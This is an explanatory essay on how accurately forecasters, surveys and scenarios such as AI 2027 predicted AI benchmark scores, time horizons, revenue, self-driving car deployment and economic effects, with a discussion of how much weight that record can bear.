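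Todd says that AI reached most forecasters' three-hour time horizon figure in April instead of December. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that LEAP asked the question between 20 April and 11 May, when the best published horizon was 1.5 hours, and that METR published the new figure for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May. If Todd's April date refers to the model's release, many forecasters were underestimating a model that already existed, which is a slightly different error from underestimating future progress. The new figure was still slightly below the experts' and superforecasters' medians.

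Todd gives two reasons for his own slow forecasts. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also thought about scores in percentage points, although a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

The second mistake is easier to see with odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. FrontierMath scores rose from 2% in late 2024 to about 41% at the end of 2025, which multiplied the odds by about 34. If the odds had kept growing at that rate, the score would have reached 91% by September 2026, close to the actual 94%. But extrapolating a trend still requires a judgment about where it starts. OpenAI's o3 had already scored 24% by the end of 2024, and a forecaster who started from that score would have predicted only 55%.

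Forecasters can also overcorrect after underestimating progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours in February, and Cotra then wrote in a Planned Obsolescence post that the time horizon would probably be over 100 hours by December. Todd's rough November estimate of 30 to 40 hours is closer to Cotra's original forecast than to the revision.

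### Earlier tests and a more accurate group

Forecasters made a similar mistake with MATH, a benchmark of problems from high school mathematics competitions. In 2021 the best model scored 6.9%. Forecasters in a project organised by the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Google's Minerva reached 50.3% in June 2022, so progress that they expected to take almost four years took less than one. Minerva wrote many answers to each problem and submitted the most common one. With a single answer per problem, it scored 33.6%, still far above the 12.7% forecast.

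In a 2022 forecasting tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts were asked about AI performance on MATH, two language benchmarks and the Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities they had given to the outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
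| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. So the low AI forecasts did not come from a general reluctance to predict technical change. Across all 38 resolved questions, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that continued existing trends.

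A group of 421 people predicted test scores well in a survey examined in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Benchmark | Score before o3 | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
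| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |

These forecasts don't fit well with the idea that almost everybody underestimated AI progress. The group was nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Some of its accuracy came from when people answered. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, people who answered before o3 gave a median FrontierMath forecast that o3 had already beaten by the end of 2024, and those who answered afterwards gave much higher forecasts. In this case, reacting strongly to a new score improved the forecasts.

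### Famous mathematical problems

Forecasts about research mathematics were decades too late. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences. Their median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. OpenAI solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier.

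LEAP's experts were less pessimistic. In 2025 their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is about a 6% chance each year, so a solution within about a year was a surprise but one they had not ruled out. They also disagreed widely, with a quarter giving more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%.

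Todd had put the chance at 7% by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those on FrontierMath, and problems that need new ideas. Many people who discounted the 2025 Olympiad medals assumed the same gap.

AI researchers haven't always underestimated the pace of progress in surveys. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the forecasts that 352 AI scientists had made six years earlier about 32 milestones and judged the forecasts "just right" overall.

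### Useful work

In April 2025 the *AI 2027* scenario gave dated predictions for a series of developments, which makes it unusually easy to check. Its authors score it by estimating how fast events are moving relative to the scenario. At 75% of its pace, for example, progress that takes three months in the scenario takes four in reality. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated the pace at about 65% in February, and Lifland and colleagues estimated it at roughly 70–90% in August.

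The pace of progress relative to the scenario may have risen less than these figures suggest, because the August assessment dropped some older predictions, including benchmark scores for mid-2025. The scenario had expected 85% on SWE-bench Verified by then, but the best model scored 74.5%. The figures also depend on the method of averaging. The February assessment averaged the results by category because seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power. Averaging the individual predictions instead would have given a pace of 75% rather than about 65%.

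AI 2027 correctly described coding agents that companies would find useful despite their unreliability. It wrongly predicted that China would merge its AI projects in mid-2026. Its authors also judged AI's effect on software research to be well behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began. The scenario has AI speeding up that research by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026. METR's study of Anthropic later led them to estimate that overall progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7, which suggests that this prediction may turn out better than it looked in August.

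The original scenario looks much less accurate when compared with records of AI doing real tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates that it overestimated the length of task that AI can reliably complete inside AI companies by a factor of more than 100. Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully at OpenAI still needed at least one human intervention. A scenario can be nearly right about the timing of revenue and benchmark scores but greatly overestimate how much work people can hand over to AI.

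Company leaders have often predicted progress too early, for a similar reason. In March 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Anthropic's October 2026 filing reported that AI wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September, 18 months after the forecast, but this covers only one company, which makes its own coding AI. Todd suggests reading a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months, which roughly fits this case. That correction doesn't help with the larger claims. Murphy and colleagues note that AI company leaders predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, and most of that period is still ahead.

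A forecaster can also predict an AI's abilities correctly but misjudge their effect on jobs. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would stop reading scans within about five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes his later explanation that cheaper readings led hospitals to order more scans, and that his picture of the profession had come from one former student who only read scans and never talked to people. By Hinton's count, regulators have now approved around 100 AI systems for interpreting scans, and radiologists are still at work.

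Cotra's other forecasts for 2026 cover several kinds of work. In January Cotra chose five tasks that AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored them in August:

- Mathematics was well ahead. Several systems had earned full marks at the 2026 Olympiad, including on the hardest problem.
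- Video and logistics were roughly on track. No AI had organised a 100-guest wedding, and Cotra found no documented case of one organising a child's birthday party.
- Playing and designing games were slightly ahead. Claude had finished two Pokémon games.

Two of the five easier tasks were clearly done and a third probably was, while one of the five harder tasks was arguably done. If Cotra's forecasts were well calibrated, about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones would be done by December, so these results were close to what the forecasts implied. Cotra judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than expected, but the number of completed tasks alone doesn't establish that.

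### Self-driving cars

Companies have long given impressive demonstrations of self-driving cars and then delivered the cars late. In March 2012 Google released a video of Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, in the driver's seat of a car as it drove itself to a restaurant and a dry cleaner. Google said it had carefully programmed the route. That September, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years.

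Google's project became Waymo, which opened driverless rides to the general public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, three years after the date Brin had predicted. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. But on 11 November California barred its cars from freeways after several had entered an area closed for construction. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year and kept operating on city streets.

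A short drive is weak evidence of the reliability that a taxi service needs. Suppose one car makes a serious mistake every 1,000 miles and another every million. The first will complete a ten-mile demonstration safely 99% of the time and the second almost always, so a successful demonstration favours the better car by a likelihood ratio of only 1.01. Improving from the first car to the second takes ten doublings of reliability, so at one doubling a year the service would arrive ten years after a perfect demonstration.

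People who concluded from the missed dates that the technology would never work were also wrong. Waymo found that, over 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Other uses of AI won't necessarily face the same delay. A programmer can test an agent's code and discard it if it fails, whereas a car crash can do permanent harm. The history of self-driving cars is most relevant to work where mistakes are dangerous or hard to undo.

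Forecasters still disagree about how fast driverless ride-hailing will spread. The median LEAP expert expects driverless cars to provide 7.3% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027 and 20% in 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one superforecaster expects 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. The 2027 result will show whether the experts' forecast for that year was too high.

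### Revenue, jobs and growth

An earlier Open Philanthropy analysis of a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus found that people underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Recent forecasts of AI companies' revenue have instead been too low.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
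| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem, end of 2025 | 2% | About 0.6% |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by late 2026 | None expected by most forecasters | None so far |

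The first and fourth rows come from the 421-person survey that Epoch AI examined. Respondents started from a revenue figure several months out of date, but Epoch AI found that this explained only part of their error. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it rose almost fivefold. Todd may have overestimated revenue for 2026, with a median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies.

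Revenue can grow rapidly while the economy stays largely unchanged. The US economy produces about $30 trillion a year, so $100 billion in revenue equals about a third of 1% of that, and some of that revenue comes from other countries. Forecasters who expected little effect on GDP and jobs were right, but they deserve only modest credit, because large national statistics seldom change sharply within two years and people with very different AI timelines could make the same prediction.

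In a LEAP question about AI use at work, most forecasters underestimated the level of use but seem to have overestimated its growth. They expected AI to assist with 4% of working time in the United States by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7%. But LEAP had shown them a starting figure of 2% for late 2024, which researchers later revised to about 4.1%. The forecasters had therefore expected use to double, when it seems to have grown by about 40%. That growth estimate is uncertain because the revised starting figure has a range of 1.6% to 6.6%.

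### How much weight the record can bear

Todd's formal forecasts don't by themselves show serious miscalibration. Three results fell inside his ranges and two fell outside. LEAP collects forecasts at the 25th and 75th percentiles, and if those were the ends of Todd's ranges, a well-calibrated forecaster would expect only about half of the results to fall inside. The size of the FrontierMath miss is stronger evidence than the number of misses that he underestimated the pace of progress.

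The results are also not independent. Better reasoning models raised scores in both mathematics and programming, so a forecaster who underestimated those models could be wrong on several questions at once. Almost all of Todd's evidence comes from 18 months in which progress followed the faster of two plausible trends. If progress had slowed in 2025, the same cautious forecasts might have been accurate.

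The choice of questions can skew the record of past forecasts towards one kind of error. People usually write forecasting questions about new benchmarks, whose scores have plenty of room to rise. They less often ask how many jobs an AI completes each month without supervision, partly because few companies publish that number. Most of the record is therefore about test scores, although many AI timelines depend more on how much useful work AI can do.

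Most of the reviewers were also judging their own forecasts or those of people with similar views. Todd and the AI Futures Project published their mistakes, but they decided which predictions to include and how to combine them. Cotra used two AI models for much of the scoring, and they gave conflicting answers on whether an AI had ever organised a birthday party. The answer to LEAP's main question about AGI will depend on whether more than half of its own panellists agree that AGI exists.

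Whether a forecast looks accurate can also depend on when it is checked. In June 2026, *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judged AI revenue to be well behind a forecast of about $100 billion a year, citing spring figures of about $25 billion for OpenAI and $20 billion for Anthropic. By July the two companies together had reached $100 billion.

Longer-range forecasts are even harder to judge. Cotra's 2020 *Biological Anchors* report estimated how much computing power AGI would need, and its central estimate for AGI's arrival was in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that many of the report's assumptions held up but treats the date as about 20 years too late. Because AGI hasn't arrived, that judgment is based on newer forecasts rather than the actual date.

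Short-term accuracy doesn't yet show whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with participants' views about long-term risks. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the year's results about as well as those who expected them later. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and subject experts 9%.
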